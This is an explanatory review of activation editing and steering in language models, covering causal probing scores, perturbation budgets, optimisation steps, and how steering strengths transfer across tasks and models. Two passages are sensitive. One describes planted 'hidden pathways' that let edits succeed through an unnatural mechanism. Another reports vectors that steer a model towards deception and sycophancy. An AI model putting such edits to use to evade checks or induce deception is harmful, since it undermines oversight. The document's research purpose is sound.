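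For all the methods, a higher ε, α or rank generally improved completeness and reduced selectivity, but some methods lost much more selectivity than others. The gradient methods could reach full completeness with a large enough budget, but their reliability never exceeded 0.552. AlterRep reached full completeness while keeping selectivity at 0.716. No standard error in the table exceeds 0.002, so the choice of test sentences can't explain gaps this large. The standard errors don't include variation from retraining the probes.

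INLP and AlterRep use exactly the same classifiers. AlterRep adds one step, a push towards the wanted value, and completeness rises from 0.331 to 1.000. Canby and colleagues attribute the difference to what each edited activation is supposed to resemble. Switching "girl" to plural should produce something like the activation for "girls", which BERT often computes. Removing number should produce the activation for a subject that is neither singular nor plural, and English has no such subject. The validation probe wasn't trained on any activations like that, so its prediction may not mean much.

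They conclude that the problem lies in the idea of removing a property rather than in INLP or RLACE specifically. Part of the gap may also come from how they score the two kinds of edit. A switch succeeds anywhere well past the probe's boundary, whereas a removal gets a perfect score only if the probe assigns equal probability to singular and plural. About 70% of the subjects in the data are singular, and a probe with no other information might assign singular a probability of 70%. A perfect removal would then have a completeness of only 0.60. Canby and colleagues see no reason for a probe to behave like this, because it never learns from edited activations. Even if it did, the effect would be too small to explain a score of 0.331 by itself.

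### Why tuning on behaviour leads to too large a budget

Unedited BERT chose the correct verb form 98.62% of the time. If BERT relies on the subject's number, switching that number should make it choose the other form, and accuracy should fall towards zero. With gradient edits, however, accuracy changed most at budgets above the most reliable one, where collateral damage is also greater.

That damage can also change the verb. In "the boy with the keys", for example, an edit that made "keys" more prominent might make BERT more likely to predict a plural verb without changing its representation of "boy". This would add to the edit's measured effect on behaviour, even though the damage lowers the reliability score.

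Choosing ε by the size of the behavioural change therefore tends to give a value that is too large. In causal probing the choice is also circular, because the experiment is meant to measure how much the model's behaviour depends on the property, and this procedure picks the budget that makes the dependence look strongest. In steering, where the goal is to change behaviour, tuning on behaviour is reasonable as long as some other measure tracks the damage.

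A model that picks between two verb forms at random is right about half the time, so if accuracy drops from 98.62% to around 50%, the edit may simply have broken the model. A drop far below 50% means the model is systematically choosing the opposite form. That rules out random damage, but the edit could still have shifted the wrong noun.

Behaviour is a better guide to differences between methods. In the December 2025 version of their study, Canby and colleagues report that more complete and reliable methods affect the model's behaviour more. So a method that hardly affects behaviour at any setting may just be weak, and its failure provides little evidence about whether the model uses the property.

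### How the ranking changes by layer

AlterRep has a large lead only near the end of the network. When Canby and colleagues repeated the comparison at every layer of BERT, with each method at its best setting for that layer, the gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. The best tradeoff between completeness and selectivity came in layer 4.

A plausible reason is that BERT encodes the information differently across layers. It makes its prediction soon after the last layer, so by that layer a property that affects the verb may lie along a few directions, which linear edits can change cleanly. If earlier layers encode the same property less linearly, a linear edit will miss part of it, and a gradient edit that follows a nonlinear probe can do better. The difference in results between layers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

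The kind of validation probe could have biased the comparison, so the team repeated it with linear validation probes. The methods ranked in much the same order at each layer. AlterRep's lead in the late layers shrank, as expected, because a linear edit damages the kind of information a linear probe depends on, while a nonlinear probe may still detect the property from other information.

Canby and colleagues later extended the study from BERT to GPT-2 and to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their published abstract describes nonlinear edits as "almost always more reliable" than linear ones, which makes AlterRep's win in BERT's last layer look more like an exception. But the question isn't settled, because Khorasani and colleagues again found AlterRep ahead of FGSM and PGD in the last layer of Llama 3 8B. The 2024 BERT figures are therefore useful as a demonstration of the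 scoring method, but not as a ranking of editing methods for current models.

### Converting a budget between norms

For any edit δ to an activation with d numbers, the L∞ and L2 norms are related by

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

FGSM produces edits of the maximum straight-line length whenever every coordinate has a nonzero gradient, so at ε = 0.112 its edits in BERT have a length of about 3.1. The 29 budgets correspond to maximum lengths from about 0.14 to about 139. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the same ε of 0.112 would allow a length of about 7.2, more than double the limit in BERT.

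The conversion gives a maximum length, but the two budgets aren't equivalent. An L2 budget of 3.1 would allow an edit to change a single coordinate by 3.1, nearly 28 times as much as the L∞ budget allows.

The norm also affects the shape of the best edit. For a linear score θ · h, the best edit under an L∞ budget moves every coordinate by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight in θ, however small that weight is. Under an L2 budget, the best edit moves straight along θ, as Khorasani and colleagues prove for the difference between two tokens' logits. If θ = (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), an L∞ edit with ε = 1 moves all four coordinates by 1, so it has length 2 and raises the score by 3.3. An edit along θ raises the score by the same amount with a length of only 1.1, almost all of it in the first coordinate.

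Much of the change an L∞ edit makes is therefore in coordinates that barely affect the target property. Those coordinates may encode other properties, which could partly explain FGSM's low selectivity. Canby and colleagues used only L∞ budgets, so their results can't show how much the choice of norm contributed.

### Comparing the budget with the activation

Whether a budget is large also depends on the length of the activation h. A move of 3.1 has a relative strength of 0.31 if h has length 10, but only 0.031 if h has length 100. This length varies between models and layers, so the same ε in the same norm can be a mild edit in one model or layer and a drastic edit in another.

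Individual coordinates also differ in size. *BERT Busters* (2021) identifies two outlier dimensions in BERT-base, one of which, dimension 308, has consistently large values in most layers. A change of 0.112 is minor for a coordinate like that but may be major for one that usually stays near zero. Larger coordinates can also matter more to the model. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, disabling two randomly chosen dimensions of a normalisation layer barely affected the model, while disabling two outlier dimensions led to nonsensical predictions.

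One remedy is to describe an edit relative to natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for edits to Gemma 3. Edited and unedited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, and their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. If the lengths were equal, a cosine of 0.99 would mean the edit moved the activation by about 14% of its length. The study also reports the range for pairs of natural activations, whose lengths typically differed by about as much as those of edited and unedited ones.

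One experiment controlled for damage by replacing activations at two neighbouring token positions, with almost the same cosine similarity at both. The replacement restored 24.3% of the model's original confidence at one position but none at the next (−1.4%). If the disturbance alone had caused the change, it should have appeared at both positions. This kind of control would also help when testing perturbation budgets, because it separates the effect of an edit's size from the effect of what it targets.

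### Can a validation probe read an edited activation?

The scores are only as reliable as the validation probes, which are trained on natural activations but applied to edited ones. Removal edits show the problem most clearly, but any edit can move an activation to where a probe's prediction no longer matches the model's response.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes one way this can happen. A network may contain "hidden pathways", units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs but become active and affect behaviour after an edit. The model could then produce the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses. A validation probe trained on the edited layer could still show a complete and selective edit, because the problem arises in later layers.

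A small budget keeps the activation near its starting point, but that may not protect against this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models and tested whether distance from natural activations could identify the edits that succeeded through them. The test used AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a task about gender, the distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across models, and never exceeded 0.62 on any task. A score below 0.5 means that the edits using the planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

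Liu also found that optimisation led edits into the planted pathways in models of every size. This is a particular concern for gradient methods, because they follow any route that improves their objective. Checking activity in the later layers worked much better than measuring distance, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway made individual units behave unusually.

Planted pathways show that edits can go wrong in this way, but they don't measure how often this happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on this kind of unusual activity, so the risk looks small in ordinary models, at least in the form that Liu's check can detect. Still, a low ε doesn't guarantee that an edit is natural, and checks in later layers are worth adding to a validation probe at the edited layer.

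### What the reliability score assumes

The harmonic mean weights completeness and selectivity equally, but a researcher who wants to attribute an effect to one property might care more about selectivity. If selectivity counted twice as much as completeness, INLP would score 0.537 and FGSM 0.490 at the settings in the table, which reverses their order. AlterRep would stay first with 0.791. The best ε for FGSM would also be smaller. It is therefore useful to see both component scores as well as the harmonic mean.

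Selectivity also covers only the properties someone thought to test. The BERT experiment tested one, whether a nearby noun was singular or plural, and about 83% of the test sentences had no such noun. An edit could preserve that property and still damage tense or word meaning. The framework can include more properties by averaging their scores, but an average can hide severe damage to one of them.

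Each row of the table is the best result of a full sweep, and the 40/40/20 split leaves no separate examples for choosing the setting. With so many test sentences and standard errors of at most 0.002, picking the best of 29 budgets probably inflated the scores by only a few thousandths. The greater limitation is that the figures show what each method can do at its best setting, and a user who guesses ε could do far worse. FGSM reaches a reliability of 0.552 at its best budget, but the score falls towards zero as the budget shrinks and the edit stops having any effect.

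## Does taking more optimisation steps make an edit work better?

More optimisation steps improve an edit only if the best direction changes as the activation moves. If the direction stays the same, extra steps just make the edit stronger. To measure the benefit of the steps themselves, an experiment has to keep the total movement fixed and vary the number of steps. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Steering Vector* with a steering method scored from 0 to 2. The method scored 0.837 with one step and 1.015 with three, but only 1.020 with ten.

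### When the step count is a strength setting

Hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), the method of Khorasani and colleagues, shows the simplest case. Suppose the aim is to make a model prefer "are" to "is". At the final layer, a token's logit is w · h + b, where w is the token's row in the output matrix and b is a constant. The margin between the two logits is therefore

m(h) = d · h + constant, with d = w_are − w_is

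The gradient of this margin is d wherever the activation is, so K steps of size η give

ĥ = h + Kηd

This holds only if nothing nonlinear comes between the edit and the logits. Llama and Pythia normalise the activation just before computing logits, so the formula applies to the normalised vector.

The linear formula also gives the largest possible gain under an L2 budget ε. An edit δ changes the margin by d · δ, which equals ‖d‖ ‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between d and δ. The cosine is at most 1 and ‖δ‖ is at most ε, so the gain can't exceed ε‖d‖, and an edit of length ε in the direction of d reaches that limit. If d has length 2 and the budget is 3, the largest gain is 6, which multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by about 400.

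HDMI has no budget, and its edit has length Kη‖d‖, so the same K and η give different strengths for different pairs of words. If d is twice as long for one pair as for another, the edit is twice as long and the margin grows four times as much.

More steps don't help if the objective's gradient points in the wrong direction. Raising only the logit of "are" moves the activation along w_are instead of d, and the gain falls to ε‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. If θ is more than 90 degrees, the edit raises "is" more than "are". When Khorasani and colleagues tried this target-only objective on Llama 3 8B, completeness fell from 0.941 to 0.741 and selectivity hardly changed. The target-only gradient is constant too, so more steps would have kept moving the activation in the same wrong direction.

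### How steps, step size and budget interact

If sign-based projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 steps with a step size η of 0.01, no coordinate can move more than 0.4. Budgets of 0.5, 1 and 10 would therefore all give the same result. A response curve for the budget ε would be flat beyond 0.4, which could look like robustness to large budgets even though the edit had stopped growing.

With a budget of 0.1, a coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after 10 steps and stays there. The other 30 steps can only adjust coordinates whose gradient changes sign. If no gradient changes sign, results plotted against the number of steps K are flat beyond K = 10, and one step of size 0.1 would have given the same edit.

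An experiment that tests the budget therefore needs Kη to be at least as large as the largest ε in the sweep. Testing whether recomputing the gradient helps requires changing K while keeping Kη fixed.

### What changes when the objective is curved

On a curved objective, the gradient can change in length, in direction or in both. A linear probe shows what a change in length does. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of p = sigmoid(θ · h), the gradient of log p is

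(1 − p) θ

This always points along θ, but it shrinks as the probe becomes more certain. Suppose θ has length 1 and the score θ · h starts at −4, so p is 0.018. Ten steps of size 1 raise the score to 1.7, where p is 0.84. Thirty steps raise it to 3.2, where p is 0.96. A single step of size 30 uses the steep starting slope throughout and raises the score to 25.5. It moves the activation in the same direction as the thirty small steps, but about four times as far.

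Sign-based steps don't slow down like this, because their size doesn't depend on the gradient's length. PGD that uses only the gradient's signs moves a full step each time until it reaches the budget, unless the gradient becomes exactly zero or changes sign.

In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) stop optimising once the gradient is small enough, so the number of steps differs between inputs. They average the activations from examples of each behaviour to get a prototype, then move the current activation to raise the probability of the target prototype. This probability depends on the distances to all the prototypes. They stop when the squared length of the gradient falls to 0.001. With two prototypes one unit apart, that happens when the target's probability reaches about 0.984. They still have to choose a step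 size, and on a path-planning task they used 0.5 for Llama and Qwen models and 0.8 for Phi.

On TruthfulQA with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this kind of optimisation raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 67.5% to 74.1%. Adding a fixed vector at the same place in the model raised it to 70.8% and changed the next-token probabilities about 13 times as much on average. Part of that difference may come from the stopping rule, which leaves an activation alone once it is close enough to the target. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of this rule from the benefit of recomputing the direction.

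The stronger reason to take several steps is that the gradient can change direction after a small move. This can happen with the gradient of a nonlinear probe, or with the gradient of the final logits when the edit is in an earlier layer. Several smaller steps can adjust to the change, whereas one large step continues in the initial direction after it has stopped being useful.

### HDMI's results

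Khorasani and colleagues tested HDMI at the final layer of Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. One dataset consists of Wikipedia sentences that test subject–verb agreement. The others come from CausalGym, a collection of grammar tasks built from pairs of nearly identical prompts. For example, "John walked because" leads to "he", and "Jane walked because" leads to "she". The table gives reliability scores, which combine completeness and selectivity, for some of the tasks. Llama's score is before the slash and Pythia's is after it.

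| Task | HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 1.00 |
| Verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.36 / 0.92 |
| Reflexive agreement across a prepositional phrase | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.94 | 0.40 / 0.76 |
| Subordination with a prepositional phrase | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.41 |
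| Filler-gap with a subject gap | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.96 / 0.51 | 0.95 / 0.30 |
| Wikipedia verb agreement | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.61 |

HDMI was the most consistent of the four methods, but not the best on every task. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) varied far more. On Llama, its reliability ranged from 1.00 on the relative-clause task to 0.095 on a filler-gap task with a prepositional phrase. Filler-gap tasks test whether a word such as "what" makes the model expect a gap later in the sentence. On this filler-gap task, FGSM changed the target almost completely, with completeness of 0.976, but its selectivity was only 0.050. AlterRep did best on the same task, with reliability of 0.773.

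The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. For CausalGym, the non-target property is the type of preposition near the end of the prompt. In four tasks, including the relative-clause one in the table, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both models, probably because the type of preposition didn't vary in those prompts and so there was no variation for an edit to disturb. On such tasks, reliability depends only on completeness.

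Khorasani and colleagues also evaluated the edits with validation probes, so a score of 1 means that a probe reads the edited activation as intended. It doesn't directly measure what the model would write. One PGD score is doubtful too, because they give 0.61 for Pythia on the Wikipedia task in one place and 0.47 in another, and the lower figure is identical to Llama's.

### Which settings produced these scores

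HDMI used 30 steps of size 1 on every task. The PGD grid contained 40, 50 and 100 steps, and both PGD and FGSM had an L∞ budget of 0.5, 1 or 10. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so those budgets allow moves of up to 32, 64 and 640 in straight-line distance.

Khorasani and colleagues list the range of values but not the one used for each task, and they give no response curves, so it is unclear how much of FGSM's variation comes from the tasks and how much from the coarse grid. On the reflexive task with Llama, FGSM's completeness was 0.534 and its selectivity 0.988, as one would expect if the budget was too small. The filler-gap score of 0.095 has the opposite pattern, with high completeness and almost no selectivity, as one would expect if the budget was too large. The grid had no values between 1 and 10, which might have suited some tasks better.

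HDMI's sensitivity to its settings is also unknown, because its grid contains only one setting, 30 steps of size 1. That setting worked on many tasks with consistent scores, but 10 or 100 steps might have given different results. At the final layer, changing the number of steps would amount to changing the edit's strength.

The team lists sensitivity to settings as a limitation, especially for lookahead HDMI, a second version of the method that edits text. The user supplies a changed version of a passage, and the method adjusts each activation to make the new words more likely several tokens later. It calculates how changing the current activation would affect later ones. Each later token adds more nonlinear computations, so the gradient is no longer constant and its direction can change with extra steps.

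The gradient also weakens with distance and may be almost zero by the time it reaches an early word. In one example, the user changed "his own bag" to "her own bag" in a sentence about a boy. The model wrote "her" and began the next sentence with "She", but the subject was still "the boy". Khorasani and colleagues suggest looking further ahead, raising the temperature used to compute the gradient, or changing the step size over time. They give only individual examples of lookahead editing, without scores for how often these adjustments help.

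### Why PGD can do worse than FGSM

On Llama, PGD had lower reliability than FGSM on 8 of the 11 tasks in the main comparison, even though its many small steps let it correct its direction and should raise the guiding probe's objective at least as well as FGSM's single step. On Pythia, PGD did worse on 5 tasks (three of them by less than 0.005), better on 4, and equally well on 2. Canby and colleagues also found that PGD was less complete than FGSM at the same budget in BERT's last layer.

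One possible explanation is that PGD's steps were too small to use the full budget. PGD needs steps of at least 0.25 to reach ε = 10 in 40 steps, or at least 0.1 to reach it in 100. Khorasani and colleagues don't give PGD's step size, so readers can't check whether it was large enough. FGSM avoids this problem because its single step uses the whole budget.

The other explanation is that PGD overfits to the guiding probe. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original activation, which resembles the probe's training data. PGD keeps following the gradient after the activation has moved away from that data, so its later steps are more likely to exploit the probe's quirks.

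Of the two explanations, overfitting fits PGD's scores better. Steps that are too short make a small edit, which should have low completeness but high selectivity. Overfitting can lower both, because the edit moves a long way in directions that have little to do with the target. On Llama's verb-agreement task with a prepositional phrase, PGD had a completeness of 0.365 and a selectivity of 0.365, compared with 1.000 and 0.831 for FGSM. PGD also did worse than FGSM on both measures in the reflexive task.

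The evidence isn't conclusive, however, because the grid search may have chosen different budgets for the two methods, and a larger budget for PGD than for FGSM could also lower PGD's selectivity. In BERT, both methods had the same budget and PGD was slightly less selective than FGSM, which is again evidence that PGD's edit wasn't simply too small. But AutoAttack, whose version of PGD adapts its step size, was more complete than plain PGD in BERT, so a poor step size may have been part of the problem.

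Both explanations are therefore inferences from the scores. Recording the largest coordinate change and both probes' confidence after every step would help to separate them. The steps are too short if the largest change stays well below ε, and the edit is overfitting if the guiding probe's confidence keeps rising while the validation probe's falls.

### Steps towards a higher reward

The same risk exists when a method optimises towards a predicted reward instead of a probe's label. RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a small network V to predict how a reward model will score the finished answer from the language model's current state. During generation, it adjusts an edit u to raise that prediction:

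uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + η∇V(s + uₖ)

where s contains the activation and the logits. The gradient passes only through the small network, so 100 steps don't require 100 runs of the language model.

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, keep this procedure but train V differently. They add one term that trains V to score the human-preferred answer above the rejected one, and another that keeps its score for the model's own answer close to its score for the preferred one. They used 100 steps throughout, with a step size of 0.5 on three datasets and 1 on SHP, a set of Reddit questions and ranked answers that they considered more complex.

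They then varied the step size and the number of steps separately, using an 8-billion-parameter model and a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Average reward was highest at a step size of about 0.5 and at 100 steps. Larger values of either setting lowered it, but the results were fairly stable near the peak. The full reward model measured this reward, while the edit was optimised to increase the small network's estimate of it. The later steps may have exploited errors in that estimate, which would explain the decline, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

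It also doesn't show that 100 small steps are better than fewer large ones. Doubling either K or η doubles Kη, so both curves could reflect the total strength of the edit. Comparing 50 steps of size 1, 100 of size 0.5 and 200 of size 0.25 would test whether recomputing the gradient matters. Ashrafi and colleagues conclude that neither setting has a drastic effect, but they also warn that the method depends on careful tuning and that good values may vary across domains. Both can be true, because a curve can be flat near its peak on one dataset and peak at a different value on another.

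Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the reward over successive rounds of optimisation in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. In each round, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the method adjusts a separate steering vector for each token position. With a competing method, AISP, the average reward per round fell in later rounds on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The team considers this consistent with too much steering, but notes that the average reward alone can't identify the cause.

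The main score would not have shown the decline because it is the highest reward among all the answers so far, which cannot fall in later rounds. It is a reasonable measure for a user who will keep only the best answer, but not for judging whether the latest edit is better than an earlier one.

Entesari and colleagues reduce the risk by penalising edits that change the next-token probabilities a lot. On 100 prompts, the penalty shortened the final edit by 28% and reduced the change in those probabilities by 71%. The best reward was slightly higher with the penalty (9.60) than without it (9.31). Penalising only the edit's length gave a much shorter edit, but the best reward was 8.39, below the 8.89 from choosing the best of 256 unsteered answers. They show only one configuration of each penalty, so a weaker length penalty might have done better.

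### Integration time and solver steps

Some recent methods describe an edit as a path that the activation follows over time. The path comes from an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule that gives the activation's velocity v at each point. A computer can approximate the path with Euler's method, which moves in a straight line for a short time, recalculates the velocity and moves again:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T / N) v(hₖ)

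T is the total time and N is the number of solver steps. If v is a fixed vector, the activation h ends at h + Tv for any N, so T is the steering strength and N has no effect. If v changes along the way, T still controls how far the activation travels, and N controls how closely it follows the path. Adding steps of the same length increases T, which makes the edit stronger.

The first few extra steps matter most, as in the example of a path around a circle. Suppose the activation starts at distance 1 from the centre, and its velocity has length 1 at the start and is always at right angles to the line from the centre. The exact path stays at distance 1. For T = 1, a single Euler step ends at distance 1.41, two steps at 1.25, three at 1.17 and ten at 1.05.

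ODESteer, a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues, is based on this description. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) explains that ODESteer treats ordinary activation addition as one Euler step. ODESteer finds its directions with barrier functions, a tool from control theory. A barrier function is typically positive in the region where a system should be and negative outside it, so moving the activation in a direction that raises the function takes it towards the desired region. The direction depends on the current activation, which is a reason to take more than one step.

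In FLAS, the method of Jin and colleagues, a neural network learns to calculate a separate velocity for each token from the current activation, the time and a written description of the target concept. During training, T varies at random between 0.5 and 2 so that a user can later adjust the strength without retraining.

Jin and colleagues tested the effect of the number of steps by training networks with different values of N and comparing them at T = 2. They used Gemma 2 2B and 100 concepts that the networks had not seen in training. The score is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

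| Solver steps, N | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.790–0.884 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.928–1.010 |
| 3 | 1.015 | 0.968–1.060 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.936–1.024 |
| 5 | 1.011 | 0.962–1.058 |
| 10 | 1.020 | 0.974–1.064 |

One step is clearly worse, but results vary little from three steps upwards. The intervals cover variation between concepts but not between training runs, so the dip at four steps may be due to chance.

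The shape of the paths helps to explain the result. In the ten-step network at T = 2, the later steps pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.7, but their similarities with the early steps were below 0.25. The paths for different concepts began in a shared direction and then turned towards separate regions.

Each extra step also runs the network again, and this added computation could account for some of the improvement over a single step. Making the three-step network two or three times as deep didn't help, which is some evidence against that explanation, but a deeper one-step network would be a more direct test.

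### More steps over a path of fixed length

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test without retraining. Its method, COBRAS, moves an activation towards examples of desired behaviour and away from undesired ones, recalculating the direction of movement after each step. It keeps the activation's length fixed, so the activation moves along the surface of a sphere. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative, with T fixed at 0.65.

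| Solver steps | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.1 | 36.9 | 43.0 |
| 1 | 37.3 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| 2 | 39.9 | 64.8 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 39.0 | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| 10 | 38.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |

The first step produced most of the improvement in every model. Going from one step to ten added 3.9 points for Llama, 1.5 for Falcon and 0.4 for Mistral. The scores are averages over three random seeds. For Llama, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points with one step and 0.7 with ten, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

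More steps also changed the balance between the two parts of the score. In Falcon, going from one step to ten raised informativeness from 73.7% to 80.4% but lowered truthfulness from 60.5% to 55.9%. This may be partly because ten steps can produce a smaller overall edit than one. The path has the same length for any number of steps, but a path that bends ends closer to its starting point than a straight one. In Llama, informativeness rose by 4.6 points while truthfulness fell by only 0.4, which is better evidence that correcting the direction helped.

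Extra steps also slow text generation. With all the example activations and ten steps, COBRAS made Llama's generation 32% slower. When Dalili and colleagues used only a quarter of the examples at T = 0.5, cutting the steps from ten to two reduced the slowdown from 30% to 7% and the score from 66.5% to 65.7%.

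## Do settings that work on one task or model work on another?

Settings that work on one task or model often don't work on another. The best strength for one steering method ranged from 8 to 100 across seven tasks, and two methods tuned to make Llama 3.1 8B more truthful left it almost unable to do school maths. Sensitivity can also be mild. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Protein Language Models*, found that a default strength of 1.0 gave 90 to 98% of the best performance across their tasks. One easily corrected cause of poor transfer is that activations differ in length, so the same α can be a large edit in one model and a small one in another.

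### Tasks

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in five categories: personas (such as a pirate or a vegan advocate), personality traits, misalignment behaviours such as deception, style cues such as capital letters, and public figures. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and tried strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for expression of the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

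In every category, the trait score rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. But scores for personality traits and misalignment behaviours began to fall at lower strengths than scores for personas and style cues, and a minority of behaviours, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering. Results also varied within categories. Double spacing responded well to steering, but steering for capital letters often worked less well than an ordinary prompt.

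It is less clear which categories respond best, because Bas and Novak's two rankings disagree. Personas and style cues have higher peak scores than personality traits, but personality traits average 90.8 and personas only 67.1. The safest conclusion is that public figures respond poorly, since they score low on both measures, with an average of 51.4.

Bas and Novak also tested whether behaviours are easier to steer when their positive and negative examples lie far apart, which would let one predict success without running a sweep. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the trait score was −0.045, essentially no relationship. They conclude that such measurements can't be used to choose a strength, but their test doesn't quite settle that because they didn't compare separation with the best strength.

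The best strength also depended on how many examples the vector was built from. For the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving as the strength rose. A value of α copied from another experiment may therefore be too high for a vector built from a smaller dataset, even when the behaviour and the model are the same.

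Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, found more agreement between tasks. They steered three models on 15 multiple-choice tasks: ten about social bias, three about moral judgement, TruthfulQA, and a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To build the steering vector, their main method takes the questions the model got wrong and subtracts its average activation on the answers it chose from its average activation on the correct ones. They tried layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32. On nearly all the tasks, a strength near 1 at around layer 14 worked best.

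A strength of 1 is a sensible first guess for this kind of vector, because adding μ₊ − μ₋ once moves the average of the bad examples exactly onto the average of the good ones. However, Herbster and colleagues scaled their vectors in the same way and chose a strength of 4 for honesty and 2 for compassion.

Cui and Chen's curves may also make choosing a strength look easier than it is. They plot the accuracy for each strength at the layer that worked best for it, so someone who fixes the layer first could see accuracy decline more sharply. They also tested no strengths between 1 and 4, so the best value could be 2 or 3 on some tasks.

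Sycophancy and TruthfulQA were exceptions. The search selected strengths of up to 32 for sycophancy and up to 8 for TruthfulQA, which lowered average accuracy on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, by 21 and 13 points respectively. When Cui and Chen capped the strength at 5, the average loss shrank to about 9 points. The best strength for the target task can therefore be a poor choice for a model that is also used for other tasks.

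The widest spread comes from AUSteer, a method that Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. AUSteer doesn't add a vector. It picks up to 100 single coordinates and rescales each one:

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + αrᵢxᵢ

Here rᵢ is the share of example pairs in which coordinate i was higher for the good answer than for the bad one. If the coordinate was usually lower, rᵢ is minus the share of pairs in which it was lower. With α = 50 and rᵢ = 0.9, the coordinate becomes 46 times as large, so these values of α are not comparable to the multiples of a steering vector.

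Feng and colleagues swept α and the number of coordinates, k, from 1 to 100. The best α ranged from 8 to 100 across tasks and the best k from 2 to 100. Part of the spread in α may come from differences in k. In one set of results, the best setting was α = 100 on 2 coordinates for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and α = 15 on 100 coordinates for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Not all of their results pair a higher α with fewer coordinates.

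Near the best values, small changes made little difference. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, performance varied by no more than 1.5% for α from 20 to 50 and k from 64 to 100. On MAWPS, a set of maths word problems, it varied by about the same amount for α from 10 to 50 and k from 16 to 50. Any α between 20 and 50 is therefore in the good range for both tasks, but no value of k is. The selected coordinates also hardly overlapped between tasks, so a new task needs a new search. Feng and colleagues found that a small search worked nearly as well as a full one.

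Results can also vary between tasks when the setting stays the same, as HDMI's did on grammar tasks.

### A case where the default worked

Protein language models resemble text models, with amino acids in place of words. Huang and colleagues steered three of them towards proteins that withstand heat or dissolve easily. They built difference-of-means vectors from 100 proteins with the desired property and 100 without it, and added them at every layer after the input. Some tasks were to generate proteins and others were to improve existing ones.

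Huang and colleagues tried strengths from 0.05 to 20. When generating heat-resistant proteins, two of the models, ESM2 and ESM3, did best at 0.5 and remained stable at higher strengths. For solubility, results deteriorated badly above 5 and collapsed at 20. The researchers suggest 0.5 for solubility and 2.0 for heat resistance, but using the default of 1.0 for both loses at most about 10% of the best performance.

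Part of this tolerance may arise because Huang and colleagues rescale the activation to its original length after adding the vector. A larger α can therefore turn the activation further but can't make it longer. Suppose the activation h has length 10 and the added vector v has length 5, at right angles to h. An α of 1 turns the activation by 27 degrees, 5 turns it by 68 degrees and 20 turns it by 84 degrees, so quadrupling α from 5 to 20 adds only 16 degrees. An activation of normal length can still point in a harmful direction, as the collapse in solubility shows.

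The number of examples also needed little tuning for each model. ProLLaMA, the third model, did best with 10 proteins on each side, while ESM2 and ESM3 generally improved up to about 100. Using 100 for all three kept more than 90% of ProLLaMA's best performance and more than 95% of the possible gain for the other two.

### Models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of models, covering 36 language models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Much of the paper concerns function vectors. To make one, the experimenter gives a model prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as "hot" followed by "cold" for antonyms. The experimenter then averages each selected attention head's output over these prompts and sums the averages into a vector. Adding the vector to a prompt with no examples should make the model do the task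 as if it had seen them.

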